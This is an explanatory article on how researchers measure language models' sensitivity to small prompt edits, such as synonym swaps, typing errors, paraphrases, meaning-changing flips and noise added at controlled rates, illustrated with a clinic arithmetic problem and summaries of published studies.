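# Testing how sensitive language models are to small prompt edits: word substitution, noise and paraphrase

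## What does changing a prompt a little at a time test?

A language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces text that continues or answers it. Prompt sensitivity is how much the output depends on the prompt's wording, spelling and layout rather than on what the prompt asks. To measure it, researchers edit a prompt in small, controlled steps and compare the outputs before and after. They may swap one word for a synonym, add typing errors at a set rate, or reword a sentence by a known amount. Many papers call such an edit a perturbation.

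Researchers change a prompt a little at a time so that they can attribute a change in the output to a particular edit. Designers of benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models, want to know how much a score depends on one arbitrary choice of wording. Researchers who study bias change a single detail, such as a patient's gender, and check whether the model's advice changes.

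The example throughout is a small arithmetic problem: "A clinic has 3 nurses. Each nurse sees 8 patients per day. How many patients are seen in 5 days?" It has 20 words, and the answer is 3 × 8 × 5 = 120. The unedited text is the baseline prompt, and each edited version is a variant.

| Edit | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline prompt) | nothing | 120 |
| Synonym swap | "sees" becomes "treats" | 120 |
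| Typing error | the first "patients" becomes "pateints" | 120 |
| Paraphrase | "At a clinic with 3 nurses, each nurse sees 8 patients a day. Over 5 days, how many patients does the clinic see?" | 120 |
| Meaning-changing edit | "5 days" becomes "6 days" | 144 |

The synonym swap, the typing error and the paraphrase count as meaning-preserving edits because the correct answer is still 120. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta, similarly requires that an edit not change the expected answer or remove anything needed to reach it. This standard is looser than requiring the meaning to be identical. A nurse can see a patient without treating them, so "sees" and "treats" differ slightly in meaning, but the answer is the same with either word.

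### From text to tokens to an answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed list that are often a word or part of a word, and passes them to the model as numbers. A common word such as "patients" may well be a single token, but the misspelt "pateints" is almost certainly split into several. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes an IBM tool with a catalogue of 68 kinds of edit and says that what they have in common is that a human reader takes the text as unchanged while the sequence of tokens is different. Invisible zero-width characters are the extreme case, because they change how words are split into tokens without changing anything on the screen.

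In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) added a single space to the beginning or end of prompts for eleven text-labelling tasks, and more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 predictions changed. They could not run the same test on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, because its software strips spaces from the ends of the input, so the edited and unedited prompts reached the model as identical tokens. Editing a prompt's text therefore does not always change what the model processes.

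The model uses the prompt's tokens to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers.

In ordinary use, the software picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. This variation is called sampling noise. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "120" a probability of 0.9 and "24" (the patients of a single day) a probability of 0.1, and that each answer is one token. At temperature 1, two runs of the unedited clinic problem will disagree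 18 percent of the time. At temperature 2 the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and at temperature 0.5 about 0.99 and 0.01.

At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable token each time. Salinas and Morstatter chose this setting to get deterministic outputs, and it is common in such studies. It doesn't remove all the variation, though. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether language-model systems behave like coherent agents, reports mixed results from attempts to reduce variation by adjusting temperature. Temperature 0 also hides how much an edit changes the probabilities. An edit that lowers the probability of "120" from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the answer unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 can flip it.

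### One baseline, one difference

A researcher takes a baseline prompt, makes a variant that differs from it in one respect, runs both through the same model at the same settings, and compares the outputs. A single item (one question or task in a test set) provides little evidence, so the researcher repeats the comparison over many items.

Most of the work in these tests is making sure that the prompt changes in only one respect. A test prompt usually contains an instruction, the item itself and perhaps some worked examples. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reworded the instruction and left the items alone. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) edited the text of school maths problems much like the clinic problem. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*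 (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only layout, such as the capitals and separators around labels like "Answer:". It kept the worked examples and their order fixed for each task, since earlier research had shown that order alone can shift a model's output. Tran took the same precaution with multiple-choice science questions, editing the question and keeping the answer options identical to the byte.

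Even a careful one-word edit can change more than intended. If "sees" becomes "treats" in the clinic problem, the verb no longer matches the one in the question, which is still about how many patients "are seen". A difference in output may come from such a side effect or from sampling noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and they concede that they therefore could not separate sampling noise from the effect of wording.

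### Edits that should not matter, and edits that should

A model's output should stay the same after a typing error but change when "5 days" becomes "6 days". *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) separates these two cases in CheckList, a method for testing language software without examining its internals. Invariance tests use edits that should leave the output unchanged, while directional expectation tests use edits that should change it in a way the tester specifies beforehand.

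They applied both to systems, three of them commercial, that rate a text as positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines ("thanks" to "thakns") changed the prediction in 4 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the system. For a directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets. Such a phrase should never make the rating more positive, but Google's system gave a clearly more positive rating in 34.6 percent of these tests.

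Neither kind of test requires the correct answer for the original text, so researchers can use unlabelled text. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) traces this approach to metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks the relation between two outputs rather than the correctness of either. However, both kinds of test miss consistent mistakes. A model that gives the same wrong answer, 110, to the clinic problem and its misspelt variant passes the invariance test.

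A model that had memorised "120" as the answer to anything about clinics and nurses would pass every invariance test. Only an edit that changed the meaning would expose it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make such edits by hand for ten existing datasets. In one item about the order of events, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA picked her. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the correct order. A model counts as consistent on an item only if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly. Models scored up to 25 percent lower on the edited items than on the originals.

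Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their sets cannot include every nearby variant of an item, so a model that passes may still be wrong on variants that were not tested. A failure does show that the model is wrong somewhere near the original. They note that the same holds for other tests that edit inputs, which would include the typing errors and synonym swaps above.

Some edits should change the response, but not to a new number. If the clinic problem opened with "A clinic has some nurses", the model should point out that a figure is missing. Golsefid included edits like this in a test of four models. The models reliably flagged missing information, but they tended to compute an answer even when a problem's premise was impossible. The experimenter therefore has to specify in advance what the output should become, as well as check whether it changed.

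### What "gradual" means

Researchers who change a prompt "a little at a time" may be doing any of several things, and these support different conclusions.

The simplest design applies each edit alone to a fresh copy of the baseline prompt. One variant of the clinic problem has "treats" and another has "pateints". Apart from sampling noise and side effects, any difference from the baseline is then due to that one edit. IBM's tool enforces this by making exactly one edit per call, and its catalogue includes an "edit" that leaves the text unchanged, to serve as the reference condition. This design can't show how edits combine.

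A cumulative test keeps each edit and adds the next: "treats", then "treats" with "pateints", then both with a third change. This is closer to the messy text that people type, and it shows how many edits a prompt can take before the answer changes. If the answer changes at the third step, though, the cause is unclear. The third edit may be harmful on its own or only in combination with the earlier ones, or the answer may already have been so close to a tie that one more small edit changed it. The order of edits can matter too. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the two gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different string. A researcher who wants to separate the effect of each edit from the effects of combinations needs a version of the prompt for every combination, which means 8 versions for three edits and 1,024 for ten.

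The remaining arrangement takes one kind of edit and raises its edit rate, the share of characters, words or tokens that it changes. In the clinic problem, one misspelt word is an edit rate of 5 percent of words, six is 30 percent and ten is 50 percent. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of edit at these three rates, measured in characters for some and in words or tokens for others. Plotting quality against edit rate shows whether quality declines from the first error onwards or holds up and then drops, which a test at a single rate cannot show. But the errors are usually placed at random, so the researcher cannot tell which one did the damage. A random error can also change the problem's meaning, for example by turning the "8" into a "9".

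Golsefid's study uses this arrangement, with five levels of severity for each kind of edit. For paraphrases, noise and most other kinds, a program measures how much of the text changed and assigns the level from that, so a paraphrase requested at level 3 that turns out milder counts as level 2. The study reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's accuracy on unedited problems. For a model that solves 90 percent of the unedited problems, the threshold is 72 percent. Each kind of edit has its own ranges for the five levels, so level 3 for typing errors and level 3 for paraphrases represent different amounts of change.

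### Where the method comes from

Researchers were testing small edits to text before today's chatbots existed. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested translation programs on misspelt sentences. The misspellings were made by swapping letters, scrambling whole words, replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours, and inserting errors people had really made. A French-to-English system scored 42.5 on clean text on the BLEU scale, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Its score fell to 10.5 when nearly every word of four letters or more had two letters swapped, and to 17.4 with the human errors. That is very heavy noise, but plotting quality against the share of altered words showed that small amounts also caused substantial losses.

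*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) searches for the most damaging letter swaps instead of choosing them at random. It uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each part of the input, to estimate which single swap would do the most harm. It then repeats the search for further swaps, changing up to 10 percent of the characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto moved a classifier from "World" at 57 percent confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95 percent. Human readers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on such texts. The method was harder to apply to whole words, because the most damaging swap may be "good" to "bad", which should change the label. When the researchers allowed only close synonyms, they could fool the classifier on only 2 percent of the sentences it had labelled correctly.

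Results of this type show the worst case within a set limit on edits, not the effect of an average typing error. Chan and colleagues found that swaps chosen using gradients disrupted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, more than random swaps at the same positions.

CheckList and contrast sets, both from 2020, dealt mostly with programs trained for one task. Researchers then began to study the prompt itself. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), prompt sensitivity became widely visible with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose results varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of its examples. Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of layout alone. One Llama 2 model's accuracy on a single task differed by as much as 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, though the median gap across their tasks and models was 7.5 points.

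Mizrahi and colleagues did the same for wording, with 20 models and 39 tasks. Their smallest edit, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction, lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28 percent but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent. This doesn't show that either word is better, because the effect of an edit depends on the model. Findings from one model therefore need to be tested again on the next. For this reason, Romanou and colleagues repeated the exercise on commercial models from 2025 and found that they were sensitive as well.

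## How is a one-word change designed, and do models respond as they should?

To control a one-word change, the researcher has to choose a position in the prompt, choose a replacement, repair the grammar, compare how the two words are tokenized and how common they are, and keep everything else the same. The steps are much the same whether the edit should preserve the answer, as with a synonym, or change it, as when "minimum" replaces "maximum".

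### Choosing the word and its replacement

A researcher can choose which word to change at random, by part of speech, or by the word's role in the task. In the clinic problem, "sees" hardly affects the arithmetic but "Each" affects it a great deal, so a random choice mixes harmless swaps with harmful ones. A fixed rule for choosing words stops the researcher from favouring those that give striking results.

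*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a program to edit school maths problems. The program finds the numbers that stand alone in the text and changes exactly one of them, adding 1 or 2 if it is a whole number. In the clinic problem, it might change "8 patients" to "9 patients", which makes the answer 135. The researchers edited only problems that the model had solved in at least one of ten attempts. They also paraphrased each one, to compare a change of meaning with a change of wording on the same problem.

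Synonyms traditionally come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. The verb "see" appears in sets with "understand", "visit" and "date". A program that picks the wrong set might write "Each nurse dates 8 patients per day", which leaves the answer at 120 but is no longer a normal sentence about a clinic. A language model can instead propose a word that suits the context. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used a model this way and had it list every word it replaced, which lets readers inspect the swaps.

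The edits also depend on the instruction given to the rewriting model. One instruction in *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) is for "word-level" rewrites and allows synonyms, misspellings and the deletion of minor words such as "the", so a single variant may mix three kinds of edit.

Tests of bias replace one attribute word with another, such as "man" with "woman". Researchers who want the answer to change often edit quantifiers and similar words, such as "all", "at least" or "maximum", because replacing just one can reverse a task.

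Quantifiers are also the words whose supposed synonyms can change a problem's meaning the most. "Each" and "all" are interchangeable in many sentences, but not in the second sentence of the clinic problem. If a researcher substitutes "All" there, the noun and verb must become plural too, giving "All nurses see 8 patients per day." Some readers will take 8 as the daily total for the three nurses together, which gives 8 × 5 = 40. An edit meant to preserve the meaning has then produced a question with two defensible answers, and a model that replies "40" has not obviously made a mistake. Substituting "Every" would have kept the original meaning.

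### Grammar, tokens and frequency

The swap to "All" also forced changes to "nurse" and "sees", so the variant differs from the baseline in three words. The simplest solution is to choose replacements that don't require other changes. When that is impossible, the researcher can add another variant that makes the same grammatical changes but keeps the original meaning. "The nurses each see 8 patients per day" has the same plural forms, and the answer is still 120.

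Replacing a word can also change the token count. If the replacement splits into more tokens than the original, every later token shifts by one or more places, and the model receives the word in pieces. The researcher can run both prompts through the model's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, and keep only pairs with equal counts. Tokenisers differ between models, so a pair that matches for one may not match for another.

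Frequency is harder to control. A rare synonym may lower accuracy because it seldom appeared in the training data, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the model depended on the original word. It is better to compare the frequencies of whole phrases than of single words, because a common word can form a rare phrase. "Observes" is a common verb, but people rarely write that a nurse observes 8 patients per day.

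Everything else should stay identical, and computer programs give the clearest example. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs and asked for their output. They made each variant by changing one operator, keyword or number, such as turning a + b into a − b. They generated and ran every such variant, discarded those that crashed or still produced the old output, and chose the remaining one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's. Running the code proved that the right answer had changed, and matching the executed lines kept the difficulty about equal. Ordinary prose, like the clinic problem, can't be run, so researchers need people or other models to judge the edit.

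### Synonyms across whole benchmarks

Kostić and colleagues tested synonym substitution on a large scale and compared it with changes of word order. Their lexical pipeline instructed a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B to replace words in each test item with synonyms while preserving the meaning and any technical terms. The model rewrote the whole item, swapping many words at once, so the results can't be attributed to any single word.

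The syntactic pipeline kept the words and rearranged them. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, located the subject, object and other parts of each sentence, and a set of fixed rules determined which transformations were possible. For instance, a sentence could go from active to passive only if it had a direct object, a subject other than "it" and a main verb other than "have". The pipeline chose one of the permitted transformations at random, and the Llama model applied it. In the clinic problem, this might produce "8 patients are seen by each nurse per day."

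Kostić and colleagues ran 23 models, from a very small Gemma model to GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks at temperature 0. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. In SQuAD, the model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has open questions about 20 clinical cases, and a language model marks the answers against medical guidelines.

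| Benchmark and score | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, word order | Rank agreement, synonyms | Rank agreement, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percent correct | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer (0–100) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonym swaps caused a statistically significant drop in MMLU scores for 22 of the 23 models. Even strong models lost points, with GPT-5 mini falling 9.3 points from 80.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash falling 8.8 points from 84.9 percent.

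The rank agreement in the table is Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that changed it. It ranges from −1 to 1. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means that two or three pairs changed order, and 0.87 means that about 16 did. After the synonym swaps on SQuAD, GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th to 12th. After the changes of word order, GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 14th to 9th.

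The researchers conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. The rankings did change, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because many of the models started with nearly equal scores. On one SQuAD measure, eight models scored within one point of each other, so a slight change in score could move a model several places.

They also conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar, but their own example gives a reason for doubt. An MMLU question describes an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and changes a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, which the rewriting model was instructed to preserve. A student who had learned Maslow's theory by name might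 also hesitate over "Ladder of necessities". The word-order version left all four options untouched, so the two pipelines changed the question by different amounts. The paper reports no human check that the rewritten items kept their answers. Some of the 7.72 points therefore probably reflects damage to the questions, but the results don't show how much.

Damaged terminology might also help explain why larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between model size and drop in score) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). Larger models recognize more technical names, so their scores can fall further when a name disappears. The smallest models had little room to drop, and one scored 13.3 percent before any edit, which is worse than guessing among four options.

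Small edits do less harm on school maths questions, which contain few technical names. Golsefid found that the stronger of the four models tested, which included OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled changes to the text well when the changes kept its meaning.

### Finding the words that matter

In leave-one-out analysis, a researcher removes the words of a prompt one at a time to see which ones the model depends on. The clinic problem yields 20 variants, each missing one word.

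Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, applied the idea to chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For each word the model had written, they deleted one earlier word and recomputed the probabilities of what came next. They called the deleted word a pivot word if deleting it changed the most probable next token and the model had actually written either the old or the new most probable token.

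In one case, the model was predicting the word after "While they are not a". The most probable word was "complete", at 14.4 percent, with "significant" close behind. After the researchers deleted an "and" 17 words earlier, "complete" fell to 8.5 percent and "significant" became the most probable, at 12.1 percent.

The researchers then asked the same model whether deleting the pivot word would change its next word. Depending on the model and benchmark, the two Qwen models answered "no" for 31 to 80 percent of the pivot words, and the two Gemma models for 11 to 46 percent. Human annotators examined 150 of the words for which one Qwen model had answered "no" and judged 87 percent of them unnecessary to the reasoning step.

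To rank the words of a prompt, Jiang and colleagues needed a score for the whole response. Let the response consist of m tokens, s₁ to sₘ. Its average log-probability given a prompt C is

L(C) = (1/m) × Σ log P(sⱼ | C, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁),

and the influence of word k is the absolute difference

Δₖ = |L(prompt without word k) − L(full prompt)|.

For this, the model recalculates how probable its existing response would have been, without writing a new one. With invented figures, if deleting a word lowers the average from −0.20 to −0.35, the word's influence is 0.15.

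Deleting the "8" from the clinic problem would also produce a high score, so a high score alone doesn't make a word suspicious. The researchers therefore went down the ranking and asked the model whether each word was relevant, stopping at the first it labeled irrelevant. They suppressed that word and had the model answer again.

Suppressing a word leaves the prompt's text unchanged. As a model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When it generates a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to set each position's weight, then adds up the values in those proportions. Jiang and colleagues set the chosen word's keys and values to zero, so its position still takes a share of the weight but contributes nothing. Every token keeps its position, whereas deleting the word would move all the later tokens and give the model a different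 prompt. Suppression is incomplete, because any information about the word that the model had already built into its processing of later prompt tokens remains.

The researchers traced the consequences in most detail for Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They found a word to suppress in 92 percent of the questions. Among those, the reasoning changed substantively in 29.4 percent, according to a language model that compared the two versions. The final answer changed in 23.0 percent, going from wrong to right in 13.5 percent, from right to wrong in 4.6 percent, and from one wrong answer to another in about 5 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 72.3 to 81.2 percent.

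These figures overstate the effect of an average word because the researchers selected words for their influence. When Jiang and colleagues instead suppressed a single random candidate word, accuracy barely changed, at 73.5 percent. When they suppressed the most influential word without asking the model about it, accuracy fell to 44.2 percent, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. The effect also varies between models. For Gemma-3-12B, they found a word to suppress in only 16 percent of GSM8K questions, and accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

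Some of the suppressed words may also have been relevant. Most were connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations, and the researchers told the model, as part of their question, that common function words are nearly always filler. But "not" is a common function word that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try a more neutral question and that the gain in accuracy doesn't by itself prove a word irrelevant.

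### One-word flips in programming problems

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) set out to test whether models ignore harmless edits and also react to important ones. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise on short exercises, each with a set of tests that a correct program must pass. They then edited every description in up to ten cumulative steps, in three separate series:

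- Deletion removed 10 percent of the remaining tokens at each step and left punctuation and code in place.
- Jargon swaps replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical term, such as "phonemes" for "characters".
- Flips replaced one word on which the task turned, such as "max" with "min".

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words for the jargon swaps and the flips. Each series ran once with the original function name, which often describes the task, and once with the neutral name "solved". Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a total of 11,853 programs.

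The researchers ran every program on the tests for the original problem. They counted a pass as a return to the old solution and a failure as a reaction to the edit. With the descriptive function name in place, about 85 percent of programs passed after heavy deletion, 46 percent after flips and 56 percent after jargon swaps. Without that name, the pass rates were 65, 34 and 46 percent, respectively. Ismailov and Asanova infer that models treat noise and meaning-changing edits alike, and ignore both too often.

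### Does a failed test mean that the model reacted?

The deletion result is weaker than the paper's summary of it. Ismailov and Asanova write that models passed after losing 90 percent of the prompt, but their stated rule removes 10 percent of what remains ten times, which leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. It therefore deletes only about 65 percent. In the clinic problem, that leaves seven words, while deleting 90 percent would leave two. If the seven happened to be "clinic 3 nurses 8 patients 5 days", many readers would still arrive at 120.

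The models in the study also still had the starter code, which shows a program's inputs and outputs, and in the runs with the higher pass rate they had the function name too. They failed about 8 to 15 percent of the problems before any edit, so a pass rate of 85 percent is close to their rate with the full text. Whether they should have done worse is debatable. The paper describes the deletions in one place as harmless noise to ignore and in another as damage that ought to make a model fail. If the remaining text identifies the task, solving it is a reasonable response, and the models could not ask a question because the prompt required a program.

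Flips are hard to score because a program that fails the old tests may solve the new problem or neither problem. After a flip, 46 percent of programs still passed the old tests, and the other 54 percent counted as reactions. Suppose the models couldn't solve 10 percent of the unedited problems. Those would fail after a flip too, so the flips would account for about 44 percentage points rather than 54. Even those 44 may include programs that solve neither problem.

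A model that passes the original tests after an edit has not necessarily made a mistake either. The researchers concede that some edited problems may be compatible with those tests. Flips can also undo each other. One flip changes "the first item in descending order" to "the last item in descending order", and another changes that to "the last item in ascending order", which is the original item. Ismailov and Asanova stopped a series when a description exactly repeated an earlier one, but this rule would miss a reversal worded differently.

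The 54 percent also pools prompts with one to ten flips. By the tenth step, fewer than 30 percent of programs passed for most of the models, which suggests that the models reacted less often to a single flip than they did on average.

The function name can also cause a problem. If an edit changes a maximum to a minimum in the description but not in the function's name, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name has chosen between two instructions. Some of the jargon swaps are also unclear. When "characters" became "phonemes" in an exercise on counting the segments of a string, all six models still split the text at spaces. Phonemes are units of sound, and text contains none, so it is hard to say what else the models should have done.

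The favoured explanation, that models fall back on memorised solutions, is plausible because LeetCode problems and their solutions are public. But the study has no comparison with unfamiliar problems, so it can't distinguish memorisation from a sensible guess at what a garbled exercise means. It does show that many programs still solved the original problem after the researchers flipped one or more words, but it is unknown how many of those programs should have changed.

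### Other tasks with a new right answer

Later and concurrent studies correct several of these faults. They find that models often give the original answer to a changed question, but their results differ on whether newer models still do so.

In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two sets of programming exercises, the fairly simple MBPP+ and the harder BigCodeBench. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in each reference solution and rewrote the description to match. The researchers wrote new tests for the edited tasks, which the altered solutions had to pass. Four programmers reviewed the rewrites and judged 91 percent of those from MBPP+ and 79 percent of those from BigCodeBench similar in difficulty to the originals. The rest were about evenly divided between harder and easier.

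The models, from the Qwen and Llama families, lost on average 11.8 percent of their original accuracy on MBPP+ and 45.9 percent on BigCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, a model that solved half of the originals would solve about 27 percent of the rewrites. When GPT-5 reworded the original descriptions without changing the task, the models lost no accuracy on MBPP+ and 5.4 percent on BigCodeBench, so unfamiliar wording explains little of the loss. These results are much firmer evidence than the LeetCode study provides, because a failure here means that the program didn't do the new task.

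A failure isn't necessarily a memorised answer. Larger Qwen models often wrote code that was closer to the old solution but usually failed less, since adapting the old program often solves the new task. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate an index by multiplying the similarity of a model's code to the old solution by the model's relative loss of accuracy, so the index is high only when both are high. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate reference solutions, its accuracy on unseen BigCodeBench tasks rose from 25.9 to 27.6 percent, while the index rose from 0.072 to 0.182. Training that rewarded working code instead gave an accuracy of 26.8 percent and an index of 0.080.

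Yang and colleagues counted how often a model gave the original program's output for the altered program, which they call reversion. They could do this because they knew the output of both programs. The table shows some of their results for common list operations such as sorting and searching.

| Model (release) | Correct on original | Correct on altered program | Gave the old output for the altered program |
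|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (November 2023) | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with programs assembled at random from a small set of operations, which were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. Every model did about as well on the altered programs as on the originals, and rarely gave the original program's output for an altered one. GPT-4o was right on 91.3 percent of the originals and 93.5 percent of the altered versions. This comparison with unfamiliar material, which the LeetCode study lacks, supports the memory explanation for the older models. Yang and colleagues also found that reversion almost disappears in reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer.

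A test of more recent models on riddles was less encouraging. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each item ten times. They were right on 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. In 90.8 percent of their errors on the altered riddles, they supplied a trick when the plain reading was enough.

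To test whether "How is this possible?" invites a clever answer whatever comes before it, the researchers gave the same items to 100 people. Unlike the models, people did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 percent right compared with 50.5 percent of the genuine ones. The researchers also checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle to continue. The better the models reproduced the rest of a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. Some pairs differ in several words, though the cowboy riddle and several others differ in just one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy dropped the least, and it usually took the altered riddles literally.

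None of the models in this test used its extended reasoning mode, so the riddles don't contradict Yang and colleagues' result for reasoning models. Two other papers are harder to reconcile with it. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, the reasoning versions returned to the old solution 4 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones after jargon swaps, and showed no significant difference after flips. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of Fibonacci's puzzle about a pair of rabbits that multiplies month by month, in which the pair is "permanently infertile". An ordinary model answered that the population stays constant, but a reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and produced the familiar Fibonacci growth.

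Models also make this error on well-known puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows to be empty, and the contestant is more likely to win by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which the right answer is to stay, and several models still recommended switching. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on slightly altered puzzles. The models rarely adjusted their reasoning, and newer ones were only marginally better.

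The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. A program has one correct output, so a changed operator leaves nothing to interpret. A changed word in a famous puzzle might be a typo, and a model might notice it, silently correct it and answer the original puzzle. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this explanation on school-level problems with subtly changed conditions, by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed the problem was correct and told the model to follow it literally. Performance on the altered problems improved somewhat but remained poor, and performance on the original problems generally fell. Silent correction can therefore explain only some of the cases in which models give the original answer to an altered problem.

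## How is noise added at a controlled rate, and what happens as the rate rises?

A program adds noise by going through the prompt one unit (a character, word or token) at a time. For each unit, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and edits the unit if the number is below the chosen edit rate p. The experimenter records the seed, the number that initialises the random draws, so that others can reproduce the variant exactly. The program ignores meaning, so it is as likely to damage the "8" in the clinic problem as the word "per".

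| Kind of noise | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random character substitution | replaces a character with any letter, digit or punctuation mark | "pat7ents" |
| Keyboard-neighbour error | replaces a character with one from an adjacent key | "patiemts" |
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring characters | "pateints" |
| Character deletion | removes a character | "patints" |
| Word dropout | removes a word | "Each nurse 8 patients per day." |
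| Random token replacement | replaces a token with any other from the model's vocabulary | "Each nurse harbour 8 patients per day." |
| Window shuffling | puts a run of neighbouring tokens in random order | "Each nurse patients sees per 8 day." |

Papers use the same names for different procedures. For word deletion, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, give each word the same chance of being deleted. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) mostly deletes fillers such as "and" or "actually", which is a much milder test.

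Papers also define the rate differently. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) uses a fixed share of words instead of a probability, so a setting of 25 percent always edits five of the clinic problem's 20 words. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, pick a share of the words and corrupt one random character in each, whatever the word's length.

### What a rate does to a 20-word prompt

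With p = 0.10 per word, the program edits 2 of the clinic problem's 20 words on average. But about 12 percent of variants (0.9²⁰) come out unchanged, and about 4 percent contain five or more edits. An experimenter who counts the unchanged variants as noisy will underestimate the effect of noise.

Applying a noise rate per character damages many more words than applying the same rate per word. At p = 0.05, a five-letter word has a 77 percent chance of staying intact (0.95⁵), and "patients" has only a 66 percent chance. The clinic problem has 74 letters and digits, so the program alters 3.7 of them on average, which damages three or four words. Altering 5 percent of characters therefore damages about 17 percent of words, and altering 30 percent damages about two thirds.

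Some edits leave the text unchanged. Swapping the two middle letters of "seen" gives "seen", and a one-letter word has no second letter to swap. A shuffling window set to 5 percent of a 20-token text contains only one token, so shuffling within it changes nothing. Researchers should therefore report both the edit rate they requested and the realised rate, which is the share of units that differ from the baseline prompt.

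Three of the 20 words are numbers. If each word has a 10 percent chance of being damaged, 27 percent of variants will have at least one damaged number, which can change the right answer. The program can skip numbers and names to prevent this, but the results then don't cover typing errors in those words, which real users make. A researcher might therefore run both versions.

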